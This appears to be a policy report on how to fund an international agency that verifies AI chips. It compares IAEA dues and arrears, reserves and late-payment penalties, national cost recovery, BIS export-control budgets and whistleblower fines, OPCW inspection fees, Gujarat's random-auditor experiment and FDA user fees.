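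Defenders of voluntary funding reply that it pays for work the regular budget would drop. Without donors, the Seibersdorf laboratories would still need repairs, and members would have been no more willing to raise their dues. This argument is strong for gifts from a country like Norway, which cannot set the agency's budget by itself, but weaker for gifts from the governments that limit the budget. Carlson and Tilemann describe some governments insisting on smaller budgets regardless of the real cost, then paying voluntarily for the programmes they considered vital. A government that does both shifts decisions from the Board to itself.

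### A large payer with its own chip industry

Suppose a verification agency with the IAEA's rules wanted to inspect more American data centres. The United States could hinder the inspections without openly refusing anything by paying its dues in December instead of January, supporting a budget freeze, and offering a voluntary contribution earmarked for tracing smuggled chips in Asia. Each step would have an innocent explanation. China could do the same, and the agency's director would know this before planning the year's inspections.

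The United States has used unpaid dues to demand changes at the UN. The Associated Press' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) calls the planned payment the largest to the UN since the Trump administration demanded sweeping reforms in return for continued support. In May The Express Tribune (2026), citing the news site Devex, reported on a list of reforms the United States wanted. One concerned a discretionary fund in the UN Secretary-General's office and aimed to counter Chinese influence. A UN spokesman responded that dues were "a treaty obligation".

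Nobody has shown that late payment changed an IAEA inspection. Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour" and see a risk to the agency's priorities, but they give no example of an inspection it dropped. The delays also have more ordinary explanations, such as the American budget calendar. But nuclear safeguards are an easy test of whether an agency can withstand late payment. Inspectors do so little work in the United States that it has little to gain from obstructing them, whereas a chip agency would spend much of its time there.

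Each of the two large payers would want the other inspected, so each would have a reason to keep the agency solvent. Earmarking weakens that reason, because a government could withhold its dues and pay voluntarily for inspections in its rival's territory instead. The simplest defence is a rule that voluntary contributions can pay for inspections only if the donor gives up any say over where they happen.

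### Reserves, penalties and payment in advance

Most of the known remedies are decades old. In *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali listed proposals to charge interest on late dues, let the UN keep unspent money, enlarge its reserve to about a quarter of annual dues, and create a $1 billion endowment for peacekeeping.

Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) explains that the UN had to credit unspent funds to its members even when the funds had never arrived. If it billed 100, collected 80 and spent 80, it owed members a credit of 20 on later bills. The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026 to ease cash shortages temporarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*. The IAEA avoids the problem by moving unspent balances into a fund for buildings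 and equipment.

A larger reserve is the remedy closest to adoption at the IAEA. Its staff proposed changes to the reserve early in 2026, and the EU supports raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget. Talks on the details are to follow in 2027. The table compares the options with the dues outstanding in the 2025 accounts.

| | € million | Days of IAEA regular-budget spending |
|---|---|---|
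| Present reserve | 15.2 | 13 |
| One-twelfth of the budget | 36.8 | 30 |
| One quarter of the budget (the 1992 UN proportion) | 110.5 | 91 |
| Unpaid dues in the 2025 accounts | 124.2 | 103 |

Even the larger reserve now under discussion would cover less than a third of what members owed in those accounts. A reserve also only covers the gap until late dues arrive. If a large member never pays, the agency spends the reserve once and then has to ask the other members to refill it.

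Automatic penalties would make late payment more expensive. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, charges 3% annual interest on late dues from the fourth month of the year and 6% from the seventh. At those rates, the United States would owe the IAEA about €4.1 million in interest if it paid its 2026 dues on the last day of December, roughly what a government that borrows at 4% would save by keeping the money all year. But a state that withholds its dues can also withhold the interest. By the end of 2025, the ITU had calculated 2.3 million Swiss francs of interest on arrears.

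The World Trade Organization takes away privileges instead. Members more than a year behind on their dues can't chair its bodies or receive certain documents, and the penalties increase with time. Reuters reports that the United States was in the mildest penalty category in 2025, left it after making a payment, and later returned to it, owing 23 million francs. The penalty may have prompted that payment, but it didn't get the United States to keep up with its dues afterwards.

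A chip agreement could set a stronger penalty for late payment. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state must give notice before anyone moves a chip. The agency could refuse to process notices from a state that was, say, six months late with its dues. The chips would stay where inspectors had last seen them, so verification would not suffer, and chip companies would have a strong reason to press their government to pay. The two largest payers would have to agree to this before either fell behind.

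An endowment would remove the need for annual payments. To produce the yardstick budget every year at a 3% return after inflation, a verification agency would need about €5.7 billion, equal to 33 years of dues at once. A levy on chip sales is another way to build up such a fund. A fully endowed agency would be much harder for a large payer to pressure, but also harder for members to correct if it became wasteful or badly run, which is the worry behind zero-growth budgets.

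Payment in advance would cost far less. Each member would deposit one year's dues when it joined and then pay every bill a year ahead, reversing what the United States did in 1981. On the yardstick budget, the one-off cost would be €43.1 million for the United States and €33.2 million for China. If either stopped paying, the agency would have a year to find other money or scale back in an orderly way, instead of learning in June that its money would run out in August. The IAEA would struggle to introduce this now, since its members have not yet agreed on a reserve that lasts a month. A new treaty could make the deposit a condition of coming into force.

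## Costs left with national authorities and operators

Members' dues pay only for the IAEA's side of an inspection. Since the early 1970s, the agency has followed the rule in paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/153, its model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the state and the agency each pay for carrying out their own responsibilities. If a specific request from the agency causes extraordinary expenses for a state or a company, the agency reimburses them only if it agreed to do so in advance. It also pays for any extra measurements or samples that its inspectors request. States outside the IAEA must also repay whatever the agency spends on inspecting them.

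### What the inspected country has to do

The state must run a national accounting system, which means measuring how much nuclear material each site receives, produces, ships and loses, estimating the error in those measurements, and investigating any difference between what one site sent and what another received. Sites also take physical inventories, and the national authority reports the results to the IAEA. The agency checks the accounts with its own measurements, but it must make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work, which helps keep the agency's cost per facility low.

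The costs of verifying chips would be divided in a similar way. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips on its register and 1% of them are missing. An inspector who picks 300 chips at random from the register and looks for them has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. The agency pays for those 300 checks, while the operator pays to keep track of all 100,000 chips and the national authority pays to check the operator's reports.

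This arrangement gives each side a reason to shift work to the other. The agency may ask for more paperwork than it needs, because routine demands cost it little, and for too few extra samples, because it pays for those itself. A state can also underfund its accounting system. The model agreement requires the agency to take account of how well the national system works, so inspectors have to do more in a country with poor records, and all members pay for the extra work.

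Paragraph 15 would leave some large chip-related costs unsettled. If an inspector asked an operator to send in a chip for checking, the operator would pay for the shipping and the lost computing time unless the agency had agreed otherwise. If the agreement required owners to replace chips that lack security features, the replacement would probably count as the state's responsibility, and the agency would owe nothing. Before the first inspection, a chip treaty would need to list which expenses count as extraordinary.

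### How governments recover the cost

A government can pay for its side of the work from taxes or pass the cost to industry. Australia, the UK, the United States and the members of Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, each do this differently.

| | Who pays | Basis of the charge | Share recovered from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Uranium producers that export | 15.1953 Australian cents per kg of uranium, up to A$500,000 per producer | 69% of the costs linked to uranium production and export (2023–24) |
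| UK | Operators of larger nuclear sites | Actual cost of the regulator's work | About 85%, though some of the operators are publicly funded |
| United States | Holders of nuclear licences | Annual fees by type of licence, plus hourly charges | Nearly all of the regulator's budget, apart from work that Congress excludes |
| Euratom | EU taxpayers | EU budget | None |

Australia charges its uranium mines, even though the IAEA's model agreement does not apply safeguards to mining. Australia exports all its uranium, and the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) tracks it afterwards under agreements covering 43 countries. ASNO's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2024) explains that producers paid a flat A$234,000 each when the charge began. After a review in 1996, the government began charging by weight, so that small mines pay less, and added the future cost of tracking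 each year's exports for up to 200 years. That future cost made up 36% of the cost in 2023–24. Charging in the year of production makes sense because the mine may close long before the tracking ends.

The charge raised A$743,000 in 2023–24 against costs of A$1.079 million. It fell short because ASNO charges for the average of the past five years' costs, which still included the pandemic, when its staff did much less. In October 2023 the Australian Government's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Amendment Regulations 2023* (2023) cut the rate from 18.7839 cents to 15.1953 cents, even though costs were already rising again. ASNO expected to recover about 93% of its costs by 2026–27.

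A five-year average protects producers from sudden bills, but it would lag behind costs if chip verification grew quickly. If a national authority's costs rose by 50% a year, the average of the latest five years would cover only 52% of the current year's costs, and taxpayers would pay the rest.

A chip authority could also copy the way Australia keeps the charge separate from its regulator's budget. The money goes into the government's general revenue, and ASNO gets its budget from the foreign ministry, so ASNO has no financial reason to keep a mine open or a producer happy.

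The UK had to build its own nuclear safeguards system after leaving Euratom, whose inspectors had covered British sites at the EU budget's expense, without charging operators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over at the end of 2020. The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations 2021* (2021), from BEIS, then the British business department, puts the annual cost at about £9.5 million. The government paid all of it for the first 15 months. Since April 2022 it has paid about £1.4 million a year, and operators the remaining £8.1 million or so. Sites with very small amounts of nuclear material pay nothing.

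Taxpayers still bear more of this cost than the split suggests, because the government also funds the public body that owns Sellafield and other old nuclear sites. BEIS estimated that the fees would cost private businesses and that public body less than £5 million a year each. If these two groups pay nearly all of the £8.1 million, each must pay more than £3 million. Taxpayers then cover between 47% and 67% of the total cost. Taxpayers would also bear more of the cost of verifying chips wherever a government owns the data centres it inspects.

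Under *The Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations 2021* (UK Government, 2021), ONR has no fixed tariff and bills the operator for each piece of work at no more than its reasonable cost, payable within 30 days. The work includes reviewing inventory reports, attaching seals, and sending an official to accompany an IAEA inspector. A British operator's bill therefore rises with each visit, unlike a state's dues. This gives operators a reason to press their government for fewer inspections, although £8.1 million a year is probably too little for most of them to do so.

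ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026) reports that amended regulations have clarified the regulator's powers to recover costs. The government must publish its first review of the fees before April 2027.

American nuclear operators pay their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), fees for its work in general, including safety. An enrichment plant therefore pays for safeguards as part of a larger bill. NRC's *§ 75.46 Expenses* also applies the IAEA's reimbursement rule to individual companies. The NRC tells them, for example through a condition in their licence, which extraordinary expenses the IAEA has agreed to repay.

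### Home costs and the gaps in the IAEA's budget

The British figures suggest that national costs can exceed a country's dues. The UK would pay about €6.6 million towards the yardstick budget at its UN rate of 3.991%, while its own safeguards system costs roughly €11 million. That system does more than the IAEA requires, because it replaced a full Euratom inspectorate, and the UK has an unusually large stock of nuclear material. But a country with many chip factories or data centres could also spend more on its national system than on its dues.

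Findlay compares states' payments for safeguards with the cost of inspecting them. Iran's inspections cost far more than it paid, and Japan, Ukraine, Argentina and South Africa were also expensive to inspect. The United States and Italy paid far more than their inspections cost, and France paid nearly €7 million more. However, the comparison leaves out what governments and operators spend at home. Japan, for example, has to keep accounts for a large nuclear industry, whereas Italy does not.

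Adding home costs would make countries like Japan look less subsidised. It would hardly change Italy's position, and other members would still be paying for most of the inspections in Iran. The Australian and British accounts are not enough to make the correction precisely, because ASNO's figures cover only work connected to uranium exports while ONR's cover a whole national inspectorate. A chip agreement could require every state to report its home costs in the same format, so that members could argue about fairness using full figures.

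### The American export-control budget

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the nearest existing equivalent of a national authority for chips. It licenses exports of sensitive goods and checks abroad that they reached the declared buyer. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025, and for 2026 it asked for 59% more, about $304 million. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reports that a Senate committee proposed $211 million. Congress settled on about $235 million.

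The request for 2027 was $450 million. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), an article by the American law firm Sheppard Mullin, breaks it down. The largest item is $151.9 million to add 290 special agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. The request also covers 57 analysts, and 38 engineers to serve as expert witnesses in criminal cases. House appropriators included the full amount in their bill, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. A committee's figure does not reliably predict the final budget, as 2026 showed.

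A single national authority can cost more than an international inspectorate. The 2025 BIS budget was already larger than the IAEA's safeguards budget for 2026, counting one dollar as one euro, and the 2027 request is about 2.6 times as large. But BIS does much more than track chips. It also controls exports of many other goods, and the 2027 request includes $19.8 million for analysts who work on tariffs.

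Avellar and Grunewald think $450 million would not fully close the gap between what BIS has to do and what it can afford. They recommend methods that leave most of the work with companies. An exporter could trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records, and use language models to read the paperwork. BIS could also accredit private auditors.

BIS already requires foreign data centres that it approves in advance under one of its schemes to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Other operators don't have to keep such logs. BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer, but not how many are still there. Extending the requirement to other operators would be cheap for a well-run data centre, which keeps a list of its equipment anyway. It would cost more at small sites, where smuggled chips may be easier to hide.

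American law also limits how much work BIS can leave with the chip companies. Nvidia and the companies that build servers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew the buyer planned to divert them. They must investigate warning signs, but they don't have to track the chips after sale. A few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, and nobody in that chain has a general duty to pay for tracking. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but checking their records often requires help from their governments.

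### Can fines pay for enforcement?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that export enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines each year. At that rate, the $151.9 million for new agents and officers would bring in between $456 million and $1.5 billion a year. BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties during the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, a record pace. A full year at that pace would come to about $476 million, so the new staff alone would have to bring in nearly that much to reach the bottom of Lutnick's range.

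Penalties in past years were usually much lower. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that annual totals since fiscal 2011 ranged from $2.4 million to over $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. The median is 15% of the BIS budget for 2025. A large case can push a year's fines above the whole budget, but BIS cannot hire permanent staff just because one might occur.

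Fines normally go to the US Treasury. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would put some of that money into a fund to pay whistleblowers. Anyone whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10% to 30% of those penalties. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. A House committee approved its version 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to Bill Sponsor. The Senate passed an amended bill on 20 May and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

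The case for paying informants is strong, because BIS often doesn't know where to look. The Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC despite American sanctions. According to Lawfare, this came to light only after the research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei chip and found that TSMC seemed to have made it. TSMC then reported the violation, but millions of chips had already reached China. Anyone inside the companies who knew earlier had little financial reason to report it. Under the bill, an informant could have received up to $300 million from a $1 billion fine.

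Fines are also better suited to funding whistleblower awards than to funding staff salaries. If whistleblowers' reports had led to all of the $258 million in fines, the awards would have totalled at most $77 million. In a year with no fines, the fund would owe no awards for that year's cases. But BIS would need staff to read reports even without fines, and IAPS thinks it could take one or two years to collect enough money to launch the programme. A small initial grant would remove this delay.

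IAPS supports the bill but warns that BIS might pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the proceeds on general enforcement. It recommends limiting the fund to awards and the programme's core functions. After the Senate vote, Senator Warner's office (2026) likewise described the fund as covering rewards and the programme's operations. With that limit, BIS has little to gain from an extra fine, because its other work does not depend on the money.

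Fines would steer enforcement towards companies that can pay. Smuggled chips often pass through small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia. These resellers may have no assets in the United States and may be too small to pay a penalty in proportion to the chips they moved, so an informant who reported one might get nothing. Large server makers and distributors are better targets for whistleblowers, even if they handle less of the smuggling.

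Fines are a much worse way to fund a verification agency. If inspections deter cheating, there are fewer violations to punish, but the agency still has to inspect, because member states are paying to know that nobody is cheating. An agency that kept the fines would also profit from finding violations, so China or the United States could dismiss a finding against one of its own data centres as a way of raising money. Awards for informants don't create this problem if a national government imposes the fine and the agency receives none of it. Washington's share of the revenue from some chip exports works more like a levy than a fine, since it comes from lawful sales.

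### Countries that make the chips pay more

Because each country covers its own side of the work, a country with many chip factories pays more than others for the same assurance. For example, two states that each have a UN rate of 1% would each owe about €1.66 million towards the yardstick budget. If the first has ten chip factories, and each factory costs its national authority and operators €1 million a year in records, escorts and lost production, that state and its companies pay €11.66 million in total. If the second has no chip factories and spends €100,000 on a small office, it pays €1.76 million.

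Sharing the cost would be cheap for everyone else. If the agency reimbursed the first state's €10 million and added it to the common budget, a state with a UN rate of 1% would pay about €96,000 more in dues. The first state would save nearly €9.9 million. The agency would need to pay a fixed sum per factory, because a state reimbursed for its actual costs would have no reason to keep them down.

The host country also gets the jobs, taxes and profits from the factories. TSMC's revenue exceeded $100 billion in 2025, so €10 million is about 0.01% of it. Governments can reasonably expect a company like TSMC to pay for its own records and escorts, as British nuclear operators do. This argument is weaker for a country that mostly hosts other people's data centres. It may receive little tax from them, but its national authority would still have to check the registers and accompany the inspectors.

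Passing the cost to operators creates another difficulty, because data centres can move more easily than chip factories. If one country charges for verification and its neighbour pays for it from taxes, a company planning a new data centre has a small reason to choose the neighbour. Euratom avoided this problem among its members by paying for inspections from a common budget. A chip agreement could avoid it by setting one minimum charge for every country, though states would have to agree on the rate.

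Taiwan would be worst off under the IAEA's terms. As a non-member, it would repay the agency for every inspection at TSMC's factories and also pay for its own accounting system. Its government and companies would cover the full cost of inspecting most of the world's advanced chip production, while other countries would pay only their dues for the same assurance.

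## Fees charged to the inspected party

Taiwan would have a precedent for repaying inspectors for their visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes states that declare chemical weapons repay the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for inspecting them. The states do not choose this public inspector. A public inspectorate may wait years for its fees. Governments can also make the inspected party hire a private inspector from an approved list, much as companies hire their financial auditors, but that inspector has a reason to please its client.

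### The chemical weapons rule

Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers weapons stocks, requires each state to pay for destroying its chemical weapons and for the inspections that verify their storage and destruction (paragraph 16). Article V applies the same rule to factories that made the weapons. The OPCW pays for inspections of commercial chemical plants under Article VI from its regular budget.

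A state with chemical weapons created the need for inspections and can end them by destroying the weapons. A pesticide company has no weapons to destroy, so the OPCW may keep inspecting it for as long as it operates. Most data centres and chip factories resemble the pesticide company, because their owners acquired the equipment legally and intend to keep it. The rule that a state pays for inspections of its chemical weapons would fit a state that had agreed to dismantle chips above some limit, since it could reasonably pay for inspectors to watch the dismantling.

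The convention has an exception that could be useful for chips. If states already verify each other's weapons under their own agreement, the OPCW's Executive Council can limit the organisation to complementary checks, and all members then share the cost of those checks on the UN scale. The United States and China might likewise inspect each other's data centres, while a verification agency checked their work and all its members shared the cost.

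### What late repayment did to inspections

GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, compares the repayments the OPCW expected with those it received. The table shows running totals since 1997, in millions of 2001 dollars.

| By the end of | Budgeted | Invoiced | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 1999 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 19.9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
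| 2001 | 23.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

By the end of 1998, the OPCW had collected only 4% of what it had invoiced, though states eventually paid most of their bills. The United States and Russia often took several years to pay because officials struggled to find the money in their own budgets. The OPCW also sent invoices late and sometimes with errors, and states withheld payment until it corrected them.

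The larger gap was between what the OPCW budgeted and what it could invoice. States destroyed their weapons more slowly than planned, so there were fewer inspections to bill for. In a briefing circulated in January 2001, Director-General José Bustani explained that about two-thirds of the expected repayments were for inspectors' salaries, which he had to pay whether or not the inspections took place (OPCW 2001). He also blamed the member states, whose delegates had raised his staff's forecast of repayments for 2000 from 12.1 million to 17.9 million guilders without changing planned spending. The higher forecast reduced the dues that members owed.

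By then, states with chemical weapons owed about 17.5 million guilders (€7.9 million), equal to 13% of a year's budget. Bustani expected the OPCW's bank balance to fall below zero by mid-March unless members paid. He froze almost all hiring and cut industry inspections from four a week to two. In 2001, the OPCW carried out 75 of its 132 planned industry inspections (57%) and 125 of its 161 other planned inspections (78%). According to GAO, industry inspections suffer most when money is short because nobody repays the OPCW for them. So governments that were slow to pay for inspections of their own weapons helped reduce inspections of other countries' chemical plants.

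Late repayments were only part of the problem. They made up less than 7% of the 2001 budget, which also underestimated costs by at least €6 million. Only 28 of the 141 members had fully paid their dues by mid-January. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, partly blamed the crisis on unpaid dues and inspection bills. It added that 31 states had lost their votes over old debts totalling only about €660,000, a small fraction of what the weapons states owed for inspections. According to Hansard (2002), the British ambassador joined other large contributors in objecting to Bustani's cuts in February 2001.

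Bustani proposed keeping repayments out of the main budget. Members would pay the full budget through dues, and the OPCW would put repayments in a separate account and refund them to members from time to time. A late repayment would delay a refund instead of an inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* still lists repayments among the sources of the 2021 budget, so members kept at least part of the old arrangement. A verification agency that charged states for inspections could adopt Bustani's proposal from the start.

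### Letting importers hire the inspector

The inspected company could pay a private inspector directly, so inspections would not have to wait for government funding. The most developed proposal for chips is Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which summarises a plan he wrote with Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Importers of certain controlled goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. BIS could make this a condition of export licences, or waive the licence for importers that use an auditor. The auditor would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the records and examine a few closely. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS, manufacturers and start-ups could apply for accreditation.

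The plan would take much of the work off BIS, which makes about 1,500 checks abroad a year for all controlled goods and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. BIS would need only 6 to 14 staff to supervise the auditors making these 840 inspections a year. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip and roughly $3,000 per visit. He treats this cost as an upper limit because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods.

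The estimate depends heavily on how many sites there are. If visits are random, a site needs an average of three visits every six months to have a 95% chance of being inspected at least once in that time. Seventy visits a month would therefore cover about 140 sites of equal size. A million chips spread over 1,000 sites would need 500 visits a month, costing about $18 million a year.

The importer would choose and pay the auditor. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. This would deter auditors from skipping visits, but would do less to deter them from overlooking what they see there. In the alleged Super Micro fraud described by Avellar and Grunewald, a defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. An auditor hoping to be rehired would have little reason to question such a person. Avellar and Grunewald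 also note that the US has no accreditation system for these auditors yet.

AI companies already use a similar arrangement to have their models evaluated. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators usually work with developers that invited or hired them, so the developers control the terms. Some developers have restricted evaluators' access and given them very little time. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo annual independent audits.

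*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safeguards for such audits, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, limits on selling other services to the client, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the client. These measures would remove several reasons for an auditor to be lenient, but the auditor would still want the client to hire it again.

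### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on that motive comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to hire a private firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

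In 2009 and 2010 Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. A control group of 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, whom the researchers had picked at random, four things changed:

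- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900). Control plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, well below the 40,000 or so that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
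- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when the colleges measured the control plants, only 41% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

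| | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with a randomly assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution where the client had not chosen them, so the result cannot be due to the new system attracting firms that were already more honest.

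Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked having their electricity cut off. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

This is strong evidence that auditors shade their reports for the clients who hire them, but the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this change mattered on its own. Also, about 30% of the plants filed no audit each year, and in the control group the dirtiest plants seem to have been among them. A chip scheme would have the same weakness, because randomly assigning auditors cannot improve reports on a site that never submits to inspection.

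The experiment also did not test whether plants would pay into the central fund, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Gujarat has since introduced a fee. The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' network J-PAL, explains that software now assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed price.

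India's national rules are less strict. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) calls for random assignment of auditors, but its rules also list audits that the project's owner assigns among an auditor's duties. If owners can use these audits to meet their legal obligations, the old conflict of interest will return.

Similar bias appears in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with few firms, but they think recent American history shows that reputation without regulation is not enough.

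### Drug companies and the US drug regulator

American drug companies, like states with chemical weapons, pay a public body they cannot choose. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies that apply to sell new drugs, and in return it has promised to decide on most applications by set deadlines. A full application now costs more than $4 million, whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug.

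The fees paid for more reviewers, and decisions came much faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need severe new warnings. FDA staff disputed their data. If the pattern is real, the deadline is a more likely cause than the fee, since reviewers would face the same time pressure if taxpayers funded the reviews.

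Companies got deadlines from the FDA partly because they were paying it fees. Congress renews the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry beforehand. Operators who paid a verification agency might ask for similar promises, such as shorter visits, more notice or a limit on the number of inspections. Each could look like better service but make cheating easier. The agreement should set the inspection schedule, and operators should not be able to renegotiate it when fees are renewed.

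### Designing a fee that buys no influence

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor can win business with a reputation for leniency. And if the fee is too low, even an auditor with no ties to the plant has a reason to skip the work.

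A chip scheme could copy all of these measures. Operators would pay a fixed price into a common fund. The verification agency, or a national authority such as BIS, would assign auditors at random, pay them from the fund and send a second team to repeat one inspection in five. An auditor who falsified five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of those inspections repeated, and an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance. On Grunewald's figures, the repeats would add about $0.50 per chip a year, bringing the cost to about $3 per chip.

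Repeat inspections should be more revealing for chips than for pollution. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but a chip with a given serial number is either in its rack or not, and the operator should have a record if it has moved. The second team would still need to arrive soon after the first, before the operator could borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones.

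Random assignment has drawbacks. Auditors who don't have to win clients have less reason to develop the cheaper methods that Grunewald hopes for, although pay for accuracy would give them a reason to develop more accurate ones. An auditor also needs time to understand a large data centre. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

States usually insist on a right to refuse particular inspectors, which would be a further problem for an international agency. If China could reject any inspector after the draw, it could keep rejecting them until it got a lenient one. The agency could instead let each state strike a limited number of names from the list in advance, then draw from the rest.

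The fund must also be able to pay auditors when an operator doesn't pay. Operators could pay a year ahead as a condition of running their chips, and the fund could keep a reserve to cover late payments. This would work well within one country, where the government can enforce the condition. An international fund would be at greater risk, because a government could order its companies to stop paying. The agency would then need the same reserves and penalties that protect it against late dues.

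### A worked fee for one site

Suppose a scheme covers a million chips at 100 sites and costs $2.5 million a year, which is Grunewald's estimate without repeat inspections. A fixed annual fee of $10,000 per site would raise $1 million towards records, equipment and staff.

The scheme divides the other $1.5 million according to risk. A chip counts as one point if its site reports its location reliably and has passed its recent inspections, and as two points otherwise. If half the chips are in each group, there are 1.5 million points and each point costs $1.

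| Chips at the site | Yearly fee, lower risk | Yearly fee, higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 50,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |

These yearly fees do not depend on how often inspectors visit. Under a fee of $3,000 per inspection, a site with 10,000 chips would pay about $25,000 a year for an average of 8.4 visits. If a count found chips missing and the inspectors wanted to return every week, the bill would rise to about $156,000 a year. The operator would save $3,000 for every visit it prevented, for example by disputing the need for it or delaying access. Under the yearly fee, the failed count would move the site into the higher-risk group and raise its fee by about $10,000, but preventing a visit would save nothing.

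An operator whose 10,000 chips are worth about $500 million might not care about paying $131,000 a year for weekly visits, but smaller operators would. The same fee would cost a site with 100 chips about 3% of the value of its hardware every year, and small sites are where smuggled chips are easiest to hide. Governments would care too if they paid the fees themselves, as states with chemical weapons do. A country with five million chips would pay $12.5 million a year, and twice that if the agency doubled its inspections. Its diplomats would also help decide how many inspections the agreement allowed.

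A fee per visit would also distort the agency's choices. The agency would earn the most from frequent visits to large, cooperative sites that pay on time, and it would lose income whenever inspections stopped, as the OPCW did when states fell behind with destroying their weapons. With a yearly fee, the agency sets the total before dividing it among the sites, so moving one site into the higher-risk group slightly lowers everyone else's fee and brings the agency no extra money. Operators would still argue about their risk group, so the rules should rely on facts that inspectors can check, such as a missing chip or a late register.

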